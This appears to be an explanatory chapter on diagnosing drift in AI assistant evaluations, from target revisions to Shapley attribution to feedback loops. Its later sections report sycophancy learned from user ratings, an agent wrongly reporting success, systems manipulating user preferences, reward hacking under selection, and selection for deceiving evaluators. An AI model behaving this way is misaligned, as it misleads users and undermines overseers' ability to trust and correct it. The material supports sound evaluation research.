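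These positions suit different decisions. A user who wants shorter answers can have them, because the choice affects nobody else and the user can reverse it at any time. A refund policy affects other people and costs money, so a change to it should need approval. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Its models can infer a preference about tone from context, but they depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed, and no user or developer can override the hard safety rules.

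### A published target and its revisions

The Model Spec is also a good example of a target with a dated history. Old versions, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 27 October, stay available, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise revisions in September, October and December 2025 and August 2026.

The document can change without the target changing. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world, such as limiting and disclosing side effects, because its models could now do more. In August 2026, it removed guidance for older models that didn't reason before answering, such as an instruction to show their work on difficult calculations. OpenAI still wanted this behaviour, but newer models learn it in training.

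It can also be unclear whether a revision changes the substance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision organised the document around five values, dropped most of the detailed style guidance and made controlling side effects a user-level principle. Thezvi objects that the dropped "style" guidance included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he regards as more than style. He also regrets the change to side effects, because users can explicitly override a user-level principle.

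These revisions complicate comparisons between models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts, using an AI judge that had the Model Spec in its instructions. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe attribute some of the increase to changes in the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models, so part of GPT-4o's shortfall may come from target drift. To measure that part, a researcher could have the same judge score GPT-4o's stored answers twice, once with the old Spec and once with the new one.

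The case also shows how hard it is to decide whose wishes count. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final text. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed the Spec in some places where respondents disagreed with it. The survey brings in more views, but the company still decides which ones to adopt.

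OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a gap between the Spec and a model's behaviour may only mean that training hasn't caught up. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged such a gap when it published the October 2026 revision.

When training teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be right if the conflict exposes a bad rule. But a team that rewrites its target to match the system's current behaviour can hide system drift. A change to the target needs a reason that would still hold if the system had never drifted.

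### Changing the target in the right order

The retailer's version of the Model Spec can be a single page. Each revision needs a date, a name and a few decided cases, as January's statement did, plus a version number and a reason. The April entry might read: "Version 4, from 14 April. Offer a replacement for a damaged item before a refund. Refund at once if the item is out of stock. Approved by the head of support to reduce costs." The entry should also list the rubric lines and anchors that depend on the rule.

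Support staff and customers should be able to propose changes, but only a named person or group should approve them. Before approving a change, the approver should read a sample of the conversations it would affect. A manager who likes "replacement first" in the abstract may reconsider after reading a conversation with a customer whose third kettle arrived broken.

Once the statement has changed, the retailer should update the evaluator before the system. Suppose the retailer changes the assistant first. One conversation in ten involves a damaged item, and the old judge gives immediate refunds 0.9 but replacement offers only 0.3. The mean score falls by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06 just as the assistant starts to do what the managers want, and somebody may reverse the change. If the retailer updates the judge first, the score falls by 0.07 because immediate refunds now earn only 0.2, and it rises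 again when the assistant adapts.

If the new rule is a legal duty, the retailer can't wait for this. It should send the affected conversations to its staff at once, then update the judge and the assistant in the usual order.

To check the new rubric, the retailer can copy a step from Guo and Wolfe. They wrote replies to each test prompt, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the judge gave the same labels when it used the rubric. When the labels differed, they looked for the error in the rubric, in the judge's reading of it and in the human label.

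When the target changes, the human scores on some anchors become outdated. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 200 anchors are immediate refunds with a human score of 0.9, and the updated judge correctly gives them 0.2. If nobody relabels them, the average gap between the judge and the human scores moves by 20 × 0.7 / 200 = 0.07, which is enough to set off a false alarm about the judge.

The managers should relabel those 20 anchors together with 20 that the new policy doesn't affect, without knowing which are which. If the scores for the unaffected anchors fall too, the managers have become stricter or want something else they haven't written down. The old labels are still useful for judging whether the assistant was right to give a refund in March, because that depends on the standard at the time.

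A stale evaluator doesn't set off an alarm, so the retailer has to check for staleness. Every three months, the people who approve the policy could judge ten recent conversations on each main topic without seeing the AI judge's scores. If they disagree with the judge mostly about refunds, they should first check whether the written policy on refunds still describes what they want.

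## Dividing a score change among its causes and choosing the remedy

The checks so far change one thing at a time. But one cause can lower the score more when another is present, so dividing the retailer's fall from 0.82 to 0.71 among its causes also requires testing them in combination. The earlier examples supposed that the new judge alone took 0.08 off the score. Suppose instead that the retailer scores every combination of old and new assistant, inputs and judge, and gets the eight means below. All the retailer's figures are illustrative.

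| | January's judge | July's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant, January's inputs | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| New assistant, January's inputs | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Old assistant, July's inputs | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| New assistant, July's inputs | 0.74 | 0.71 |

"Inputs" here means whole situations, including how customers and outside tools respond. The retailer already has transcripts for the top and bottom rows, so it needs new answers only for the middle two. Generating all four sets with the same test software is safer, because otherwise a fault in the replay would affect only the middle rows and look like an effect of the assistant or the inputs.

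Both judges then score every answer, which statisticians call a crossed design. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses this design to stop differences between judges from distorting a model's score. Its statistical model gives each judge a fixed offset and leaves all interactions in the error term. The retailer can't leave them all there, because one of them is part of what it wants to explain.

### Why the order matters

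If we start at 0.82 and replace the assistant first, the score falls to 0.80, so the assistant accounts for 0.02. If we replace it last, after the inputs and the judge, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.71, so it accounts for 0.04. The new assistant is worse than the old one on both months' inputs, but the gap is twice as large on July's. Perhaps it handles missing parcels badly, and few customers asked about them in January.

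The judge is simpler. It takes 0.03 off in every row, so its contribution is the same whenever we change it.

The usual way to deal with order is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. It is the average of a cause's contributions over all possible orders. With three causes there are six orders:

- In the three orders where the assistant changes before the inputs, the assistant accounts for 0.02, the inputs for 0.06 and the judge for 0.03.
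- In the three where the inputs change before the assistant, the figures are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03.

The averages are 0.03 for the assistant, 0.05 for the inputs and 0.03 for the judge, which add up to the full 0.11. We can also calculate the assistant's share directly from the table:

⅓ × (0.82 − 0.80) + ⅙ × (0.78 − 0.74) + ⅙ × (0.79 − 0.77) + ⅓ × (0.75 − 0.71) = 0.03.

The weights are the proportions of orders in which the assistant changes first, just after the inputs, just after the judge, and last.

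The Shapley value is the only additive division that meets four conditions (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining the "Why"*). The shares add up to the total, a cause that never makes a difference gets zero, causes that always contribute equally get equal shares, and when two measures are added, each cause's share is the sum of its shares for the two measures. Shares can be negative. If a better assistant had added 0.05 while harder questions took 0.05 away, the mean would not change, but the eight scores would still show both effects.

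### A rule for sharing, not a discovery

These conditions make the Shapley value a reasonable convention, but they don't show that the assistant caused half of the interaction. The extra 0.02 appears only when the new assistant runs on July's inputs, and the Shapley value assigns 0.01 to each because it splits an interaction between two causes equally.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation*, illustrated the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin was writing about attempts to divide a trait between genes and environment, but his argument applies to any causes that interact.

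*Experience Rot* (2026) describes an AI agent that schedules an event and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests", but the agent still uses "attendees" on the next task. The service accepts the request but stores an event with no participants, and the agent tells the user that the task succeeded. An agent with no memory of the earlier task reads the new definition and succeeds. With out-of-date experience, the success rate dropped to 23%, far below that of agents with no experience. The memory was harmless before the change, and the change does little harm to an agent without the memory, so nearly all of the damage comes from the interaction between the two. A Shapley calculation would split it about equally between system and environment, but as with the outdated GitLab notes, the agent's owner can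 change only the memory.

The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the assistant has extra trouble with July's inputs only when it has both its new model and its new instructions. If we count those as two causes, we split the 0.02 three ways instead of two, and the inputs' share falls from 0.05 to about 0.047 even though nothing else has changed. Each added cause doubles the number of scores to collect, so five causes would need 32 scores.

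### The method in economics and machine learning

Economists had the same trouble with order when dividing up changes in inequality. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, proposed a general framework based on the Shapley value. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend it mainly as a convenient alternative to other decompositions, which often depend on the order of the steps and whose parts need not add up to the whole.

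*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to changes in a model's performance between two settings. Its "players" are the processes that generate the data, such as the age distribution of patients or the relationship between age and vital signs. The model stays fixed. For each set of processes, the method estimates how performance would change if only that set changed to its new state. It then averages each process's contribution over the orders in which the processes could change.

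The user has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show why with a small example in which two different causal explanations produce exactly the same loss of performance, so the data can't be used to choose between them. The method also assumes that the processes change independently, which fails when one kind of drift causes another (the subject of the next section). The retailer needs less theory for its table because the retailer itself swaps the assistant and the judge, but it still has to assume independence.

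Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using data from hospitals in the American Midwest, after deliberately removing some of the older patients, and tested it on data from the South. The model's error was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that increase (29.5%) to the difference in age. Adding older patients to the training data and retraining the model reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on all the data together or on the 250 Southern cases alone.

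Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to medical imaging in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They studied a model that outlines brain lesions in scans from 53 people with multiple sclerosis. They separated the effect of different scanners from the effect of different doctors drawing the reference outlines, which is close to separating environment from evaluator. When they changed the doctor, the method attributed 7.4% to the outlines and 1.6% to the images. When they changed the hospital, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the outlines. In each case the larger average matched what had changed, but the spread around every average was larger than the average itself. Gordaliza and colleagues say the method still needs testing on artificial data where the true shares are known.

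### From shares to repairs

The retailer's shares would be uncertain too. With 545 questions from each month and the spreads assumed earlier, a 95% interval for the assistant's share would run from about 0.015 to 0.045. The inputs' share would be somewhere between 0.02 and 0.08, because that comparison uses different questions. The interaction is the least certain. Detecting 0.02 reliably takes

n = 2.8² × (0.25² + 0.25²) / 0.02² = 2,450 questions from each month.

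A long argument between two teams about who owns the interaction is therefore probably an argument about noise.

Repairing a cause can also raise the score by more or less than that cause's share. Restoring the old assistant today would raise the score from 0.71 to 0.75, a gain of 0.04, while the assistant's share is 0.03. I would use the 0.04 to choose a remedy, because the retailer has to repair the assistant under July's conditions. The Shapley shares are more useful for reporting what happened or for dividing a bill between suppliers.

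The change in inputs accounts for the largest share of the score change, but the retailer can't bring back the bankrupt courier. It has to estimate how much of the score it could recover with an available remedy, such as giving the assistant access to data on parcels in the depot. It can test that remedy on a sample of July's questions before building it for everyone.

Averages can also hide damage that a repair should address. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy while breaking individual cases that used to work. No single signal predicted which cases would break, but some were informative enough to support a trial of selectively falling back to the old model. Li also found that a monitor pooling all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while one that tracked topics separately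 could. The retailer should therefore make the table for each main topic, even if some cells are noisy.

### The target needs its own comparison

None of the eight scores shows whether what the managers want has changed. To measure how much such a change affects the score, the retailer asks a panel in September to score the new assistant's July conversations twice. The mean is 0.76 against the March requirements, which predate the change in refund policy, and 0.66 against the September requirements. The same people apply both versions of the requirements in the same week, in random order, so a stricter panel can't explain the difference.

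The target change therefore lowers the score by 0.10 on the panel's scale. Adding this to the other shares to get a total decline of 0.21 would be wrong for several reasons.

The AI judge's score fell by 0.11, and the three shares already account for all of that fall. The judge did not have September's requirements, and a point on its scale may not equal a point on the panel's. The 0.10 applies only to the new assistant's answers to July's customers. The old assistant might have lost more or less under the new requirements.

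The same cause may also be counted twice. If a colleague made the judge stricter partly to enforce the new refund policy, some of the judge's 0.03 is an authorised update, and the managers' decision contributed to both numbers.

To include the target in the same sum, the retailer needs a second table. The panel would score all four sets of answers against both versions of the requirements, and the requirements would replace the judge as the third cause. This is a lot of work for people, but it is worth at least scoring the old assistant's answers to July's inputs against September's requirements. If that score is also about 0.66, a rollback won't give the managers what they now want.

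### When a score is missing

Most teams won't be able to fill all eight cells. What they can still say depends on what they have lost.

*The old judge is gone.* This is the least serious loss. The retailer still has January's original mean of 0.82 and can use July's judge to fill the whole right-hand column. That column gives 0.03 for the assistant and 0.05 for the inputs, and the top row gives 0.03 for the judge. The retailer only has to assume that the judge is equally strict in every row. This assumption can fail. The new Gemma judge that Zhang and Yang tested scored weak proposals more harshly and strong ones more leniently.

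*The old model is gone.* The old assistant can't answer July's questions, so the third row is empty. The retailer can still replace the assistant first and the inputs second, which gives 0.02 for the assistant and 0.06 for the inputs. It should report these as results for that order, not as Shapley shares.

It could also estimate the missing row by reweighting the old assistant's scores. Suppose the old assistant averaged 0.74 on missing parcels and 0.82 on everything else. If missing parcels rise from 5% of conversations to 50%, its predicted mean is 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.78. Zhang and colleagues estimate their missing combinations on the same principle. Like the environment comparison, this works only if the two periods overlap. It also assumes that the old assistant would have done as well on July's parcel questions as on January's, which is doubtful after the courier's collapse.

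An estimate that assumes the wrong cause of a score change can be less accurate than assuming the score hasn't changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less or because a database fault fills their records with zeros. Reweighting assumes that people have changed. When they had, its estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01 on average. When the fault was the cause, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that performance hadn't changed. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real change in listening.

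*The old environment can't be recreated.* The second row is empty because the new assistant can't be run in January's environment. If the old assistant still runs and is safe enough, the retailer can instead have it handle a small random share of today's customers. July's judge then scores the old assistant 0.75 and the new one 0.71, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to roll back.

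*Both the old model and the old world are gone.* The retailer can still separate the judge's 0.03 from the other 0.08, but it can't divide the 0.08 between the assistant and the environment, so it should report that part as one joint figure. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) does something similar when explaining a change in a model's average prediction, such as why a bank approves more loans. It attributes what it can to shifts in the proportions of different groups and lists the rest as "unexplained". In an example on breast-cancer data, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on which decision tree defined the groups.

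Another option is to calculate an upper limit on the change in error. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) does this for cases where a model's owner replaces it with one trained on shifted data. The limit has separate terms for the new model and the shifted inputs. These terms can add up to more than the actual change, so they suggest where to look but aren't shares of it.

It is much easier to prevent the gap by collecting the old assistant's answers to current questions before its model retires.

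### Four wrong remedies

A wrong diagnosis can do harm in either direction. Li mentions teams that roll back a healthy product because the judge changed, and teams that release a worse product because they dismissed the alarm as "just the judge". The table adds two mistakes whose damage can last longer, because they change the system or the standard itself.

| What has happened | Wrong remedy | Consequence |
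|---|---|---|
| The judge is stricter or the questions are harder, and the assistant is sound | Roll back the assistant | The score hardly recovers, and customers lose whatever the new version did better |
| The judge has become harsher by accident | Retrain the assistant to please it | The score rises as the assistant learns the judge's quirks, and behaviour that customers liked may disappear |
| The assistant has got worse | Recalibrate the judge until the old mean returns | The dashboard looks normal while customers keep getting bad answers, and later declines start from a lower level |
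| The assistant no longer does what the managers want | Rewrite the requirements to match what it does | The fault becomes policy, and every later test approves it |

Engineers can easily roll back a sound system by mistake, because a falling average looks like strong evidence of a fault. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an online service whose success rate fell from 71% to 67% within a minute. Success had risen in both of its data centres, from 80% to 90% in one and from 50% to 55% in the other. The average fell because the weaker centre received five times as many requests as before. Undoing the latest change could have lowered the success rate in both centres.

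The retailer should correct for the judge only by the amount that re-scoring old transcripts or anchors supports, which is 0.03 in the example. Adding 0.11 would restore January's mean but hide the effects of all other causes, including any real decline.

The requirements can also change without anyone deciding to lower them. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) studied the common practice of asking a language model to review and improve a judge's checklist. The revisions moved the standard towards the reviewing model's own and deleted exactly the checks that had come from human labels. A safeguard that worked partly by freezing items based on their origin kept nearly all the checklists at their starting quality. The retailer can do a simple version of this by marking every line a manager asked for and requiring a manager's approval to remove it.

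### The order of checks

The best order starts with checks that are cheap and that later checks depend on.

1. Save the current assistant, judge, requirements and a sample of full transcripts before anyone tries a repair. A hasty fix can destroy half of the table.
2. List what changed and when, from release notes, edit histories and a call to the managers. An overnight fall suggests an update, while a slow one suggests customers or raters, though neither is proof.
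3. Compare the fall with the null test. If it is within the noise, collect more data before looking for causes.
4. Have the current judge re-score January's transcripts and the anchors.
5. Run the old and new assistants on the same questions, with the same judge.
6. Compare the months' inputs, correct answers and tool responses to explain what remains.
7. Have the panel compare the old and new requirements. This doesn't depend on the AI judge, so it can start as soon as the managers mention a change.

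The retailer can stop early once it knows enough to act. If re-scoring January's transcripts reproduces the whole fall in the score and customers aren't complaining, there is little reason to build the full table. But even if a change in the judge accounts for most of the fall, the assistant may also have got worse, and customer complaints are a reason to continue.

### Acting before the diagnosis is complete

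All this could take weeks, and some faults need action sooner. If the assistant is sending customers' addresses to strangers or paying refunds twice, the retailer should switch off that function at once and look for the cause afterwards. Leest and colleagues mention two interim measures for a model whose performance is in doubt: switching to a fallback and warning the people who rely on its output.

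For less serious faults, a rough calculation helps. Suppose that passing missing-parcel questions to staff costs an extra £300 a day, and that the assistant's mistakes on those questions, if it is making them, cost £2,000 a day. If staff would prevent nearly all of that loss, passing them the questions is worthwhile once the probability of a real fault exceeds 300 / 2,000, or 15%. The retailer doesn't need to know whether the new model or the courier's collapse caused the fault, because staff can handle the questions in either case.

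Early measures should be easy to undo, such as handing questions to staff, limiting refunds or restoring a saved version. Retraining the assistant, relabelling the anchors and rewriting the requirements should wait until the remaining checks are done, because they alter the references used in those checks.

An early rollback can also be a test if the retailer writes down in advance the score it expects. In the example, restoring the old assistant should raise July's score to about 0.75. If it rises to 0.80 instead, either the replay was faulty or something else changed on the same day.

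## When one kind of drift causes another

Each of the four kinds of drift is named for where a change is found, but the change may have started elsewhere. Suppose the retailer's new assistant refunds damaged items at once without asking for a photo. Word spreads, and by July many customers falsely claim that their kettles arrived broken. This makes July's questions harder than January's, so comparing old and new parts attributes most of the fall to inputs. That is correct for July, but the assistant caused the change in customers' behavior.

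The comparison can't show this, because some of its mixed scores describe situations that would never have arisen. For example, one is the score for the old assistant answering July's customers, but those customers would not have learned the trick if the old assistant had stayed. Shapley shares average over the same scores, so they have the same problem. A rollback may also help less than expected, because people who have learned to claim a broken kettle will keep trying.

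To find the first cause, the retailer has to change one part of the live service for some people and see whether the other parts change too.

### When the system changes what people want

Most methods for training AI assume that a person's wishes stay put while the AI learns to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. In their model, each action can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's outlook, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value of an action a is

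R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s′ is the state that follows. The same action in the same state can therefore be good under one outlook and bad under another.

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. With his natural outlook, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates being shown them at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural outlook.

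Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, and that doing nothing counts as zero. Showing him the theories for n steps earns

−100 + 100 × (n − 1),

which is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore always convert him. Nobody has to tell it to manipulate Bob, because changing what he likes is simply the best way to get high ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

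One fix is to record Bob's wishes at the start and serve only those, which works if he starts with his natural outlook. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Asking him for his wishes every year doesn't help, because he asks for more of the same. A system with a fixed target can also still influence the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into it, and he is miserable from then on.

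Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Some use the person's wishes at each moment, at the start or at the end, and one uses the wishes the person would have had without the AI. Every objective failed in at least one example, either by rewarding influence the person would not want or by being too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective accepts only behaviour that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. For Bob, that rules out everything except inaction. Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the user loses trust later.

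These are toy cases, built to show that each objective can fail, so we can't infer from them how often real systems behave this way. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence was wrong. A pupil who hates the first week of piano lessons and loves every week after that would give the same ratings as Bob. The two cases differ in whether the change was legitimate, which the previous sections left to the principals to judge.

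Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, because people form many of their preferences while using tools, talking to others and even answering questions about what they want. They therefore want developers to govern the path a person's preferences take, so that it stays coherent, rests on good evidence, resists manipulation and has the person's approval on reflection. This approach avoids treating inaction as the only safe choice. But Bob the conspiracy theorist may also approve, on reflection, of the path his preferences took, so someone still has to decide which reflection counts.

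An assistant can also change people by holding them back. Tomašev and colleagues, whose model of an assistant's outdated record appeared earlier, let that record pull on the user. In the simplest version, the user's values V change at each step by

α × (M − V) + w × (E − V).

M is the record, E is the set of values that suits current conditions, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and λ is the record's update rate, as before. If E moves at a steady rate, the user lags behind it by (α + λ) / (λw) steps. With the paper's default values (α and λ both 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the pull. Yet the gap between the user and the record is 10 steps in both cases, so a company that checks only how well its assistant matches its users couldn't tell whether the assistant is holding them back. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces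 the user's lag from 40 to 24 steps.

There is some evidence that AI can shift opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved towards its views. They also cite Costello and colleagues, who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

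The retailer could detect this kind of influence with a control group that doesn't use the system. Carroll and colleagues likewise define influence as a departure from how the person's wishes would have changed if the system had done nothing. The retailer could send a random group of customers to its staff for six months, then ask everyone how quickly a refund should arrive. If 60% of the assistant's customers expect one immediately, compared with 45% of the others, the 15-point difference comes from being served by the assistant instead of staff. Detecting a difference that large takes about 170 customers in each group.

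The control customers will still hear about other people's refunds and use other companies' assistants, so the comparison won't detect any change that this causes in both groups. The experiment also gives only an average, so it can't show whether a particular customer would have changed her mind anyway. It doesn't work for the managers, because five people are too few to divide into groups.

### When the system changes its own environment

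A bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their framework, the data depend on the model. If the bank uses model f, it then sees data from the distribution D(f). Ordinary retraining repeats one step:

f_new = the model with the lowest average error on D(f_old).

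A model is at a *stable point* if retraining gives the same model back, because it already has the lowest error on the data it produces.

They illustrate this with a biased coin, which we can adapt to lending. Suppose that 70% of risky-looking applicants default if the bank charges them the standard rate. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and every 10 points by which its prediction exceeds 50% add 2 points to the true default rate. The bank learns from its first data to predict 70%, and the true rate rises to 74%. It retrains and predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. Each round closes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%, the stable point at which the prediction matches the true default rate.

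Someone watching the data would see the environment drift for a few rounds and then settle. The model is then accurate and no alarm sounds, even though the bank's own interest rates cause 5 of the 75 points.

The stable point doesn't give the lowest error. If the bank predicted 83.3%, the true rate would be 76.7%. Although the prediction would be too high, the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because outcomes become easier to predict as the rate moves away from one half. Likewise, predicting too low a rate for safe-looking applicants would reduce the error. Low error is therefore a poor goal when a system can affect what it predicts. A bank that searched for the model with the lowest error, taking its own influence into account, would push more risky-looking applicants into default.

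Retraining may also never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives a condition under which it does:

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the error rises away from the best model, and β how fast the slope of the error can change. If the condition fails, there is no guarantee. For example, if a navigation app sends everyone down a quiet road, that road becomes busy, and the app then learns to send everyone back to the original road. To the app's engineers, this would look like constant environment drift.

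When retraining does settle, the result can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the only model retraining can settle on has the highest error of all possible models, once we count each model's effect on the data. So the retailer's monthly scores levelling off doesn't show that its assistant is good.

Perdomo and colleagues' framework also covers people who adapt on purpose, like the customers with intact kettles. The retailer can test whether its new assistant is causing the false claims by pausing the update in some regions. If false claims rise only where the new assistant runs, it is probably the cause. Dividing by region is better than dividing by customer, because neighbours share tricks. The bank can run a similar test by charging a random group the standard rate, whatever its model predicts. In the example, 70% of that group would default, compared with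 75% of the rest, and detecting the difference would take about 1,250 loans in each group.

The test still can't detect effects that reach both groups, such as a rival shop changing its own refund policy in response. It also measures responses only to the two versions the retailer ran. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. A recession halfway through the test would break that assumption, and only comparisons between groups at the same time would then be informative.

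### When the evaluator changes the system

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scored the model's replies during training with a mixture of reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

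OpenAI's standing guidance for its models already discouraged flattery, so the target had stayed the same. The scoring changed first, and the model changed because it learned from the scores. A rollback fixes the model but not the scoring, so training again with the same mixture of signals could produce the same behaviour.

The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the training reward and the trial result.

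In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Delayed ratings would help, because a retail customer may give a thumbs-up to "your parcel will arrive tomorrow" but rate it differently three days later when the parcel hasn't come. Ratings from outsiders who read the conversation would also help, because they aren't the ones being flattered.

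The most direct test is to train a second copy of the model without the new signal. If only the copy with the signal flatters people, the signal is the cause. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and reports no such comparison. With four changes in one update, finding every interaction would take 16 training runs, so a company may never learn how much each change contributed. Some users may also still prefer the flattering model a month later, and ratings can't be used to decide whether the company should give it to them.

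### When the evaluator stays the same

A system can drift even when its evaluator doesn't change. In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the alignment drift hypothesis, that a system will become misaligned if developers repeatedly modify it and choose the modifications using fixed but unreliable metrics. On this view, misalignment can arise even if nobody intends it and no single modification looks dangerous. Re-scoring old transcripts would not reveal the drift, because the evaluator would score them the same as before.

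*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of how drawing several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward can go wrong in one round. A model can give three replies, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward correctly ranks the best reply (0.62) above the second (0.48), but a quirk gives the worst one 0.64.

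| Replies drawn | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection by reward improves replies because it removes mediocre ones. As selection increases, it eventually favors rare bad replies whose reward is too high, and quality falls. The reward keeps rising throughout, so a team that watched only the reward would never see the decline.

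Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for training on human preferences. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the total to 1, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing earns one more point of reward than correcting the user. With that reward unchanged, the model agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. Agreement rises whenever the agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the correcting ones. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to prevent the rise.

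But an imperfect evaluator doesn't have to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks every reply correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour something the system can learn to do. In an experiment by Wahi that the paper describes, a changed prompt raised the match between an AI's explanations and the reference ones from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the reference vocabulary, but the AI became no more precise at identifying defects.

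The best large-scale evidence on repeated selection concerns skill rather than values. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts, skills or notes and keeping the versions that score higher. On a set of difficult computing tasks, the usual selection methods picked the better of two candidate skills 45% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. The candidates included better skills, but the scores were too noisy to identify them.

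Zeng and colleagues found that many of the large gains some methods had reported on other benchmarks came from shortcuts, such as using an answer format that the grader happened to require. Adding one sentence to the original prompt typically recovered 90% of the gain. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8. Noisy selection had therefore kept large false improvements while losing small real ones.

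The same thing can happen to the retailer on a smaller scale. Suppose it tries ten new prompts a month, all exactly as good as the old one, and its scores have a standard error of 0.02. The best of the ten will appear to beat the old prompt by about 0.03. After a year, the gains in the monthly reports will add up to about 0.37, although nothing has improved. Scoring each winner again on new questions would reveal this.

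Noise alone would make a system change in random directions, but the hypothesis requires it to move in a bad one. Two theoretical papers describe how that could happen. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that if deceiving human evaluators helps an AI produce successors, over and above its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. In the simulations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), deceptive beliefs could become permanent even when test results had a correlation of 0.8 with true value. Deception fell significantly only when better evaluators, adaptive tests and a supply of new variations were combined. Both papers assume that deception can be advantageous, so they support the logic of the hypothesis without showing that real systems follow it.

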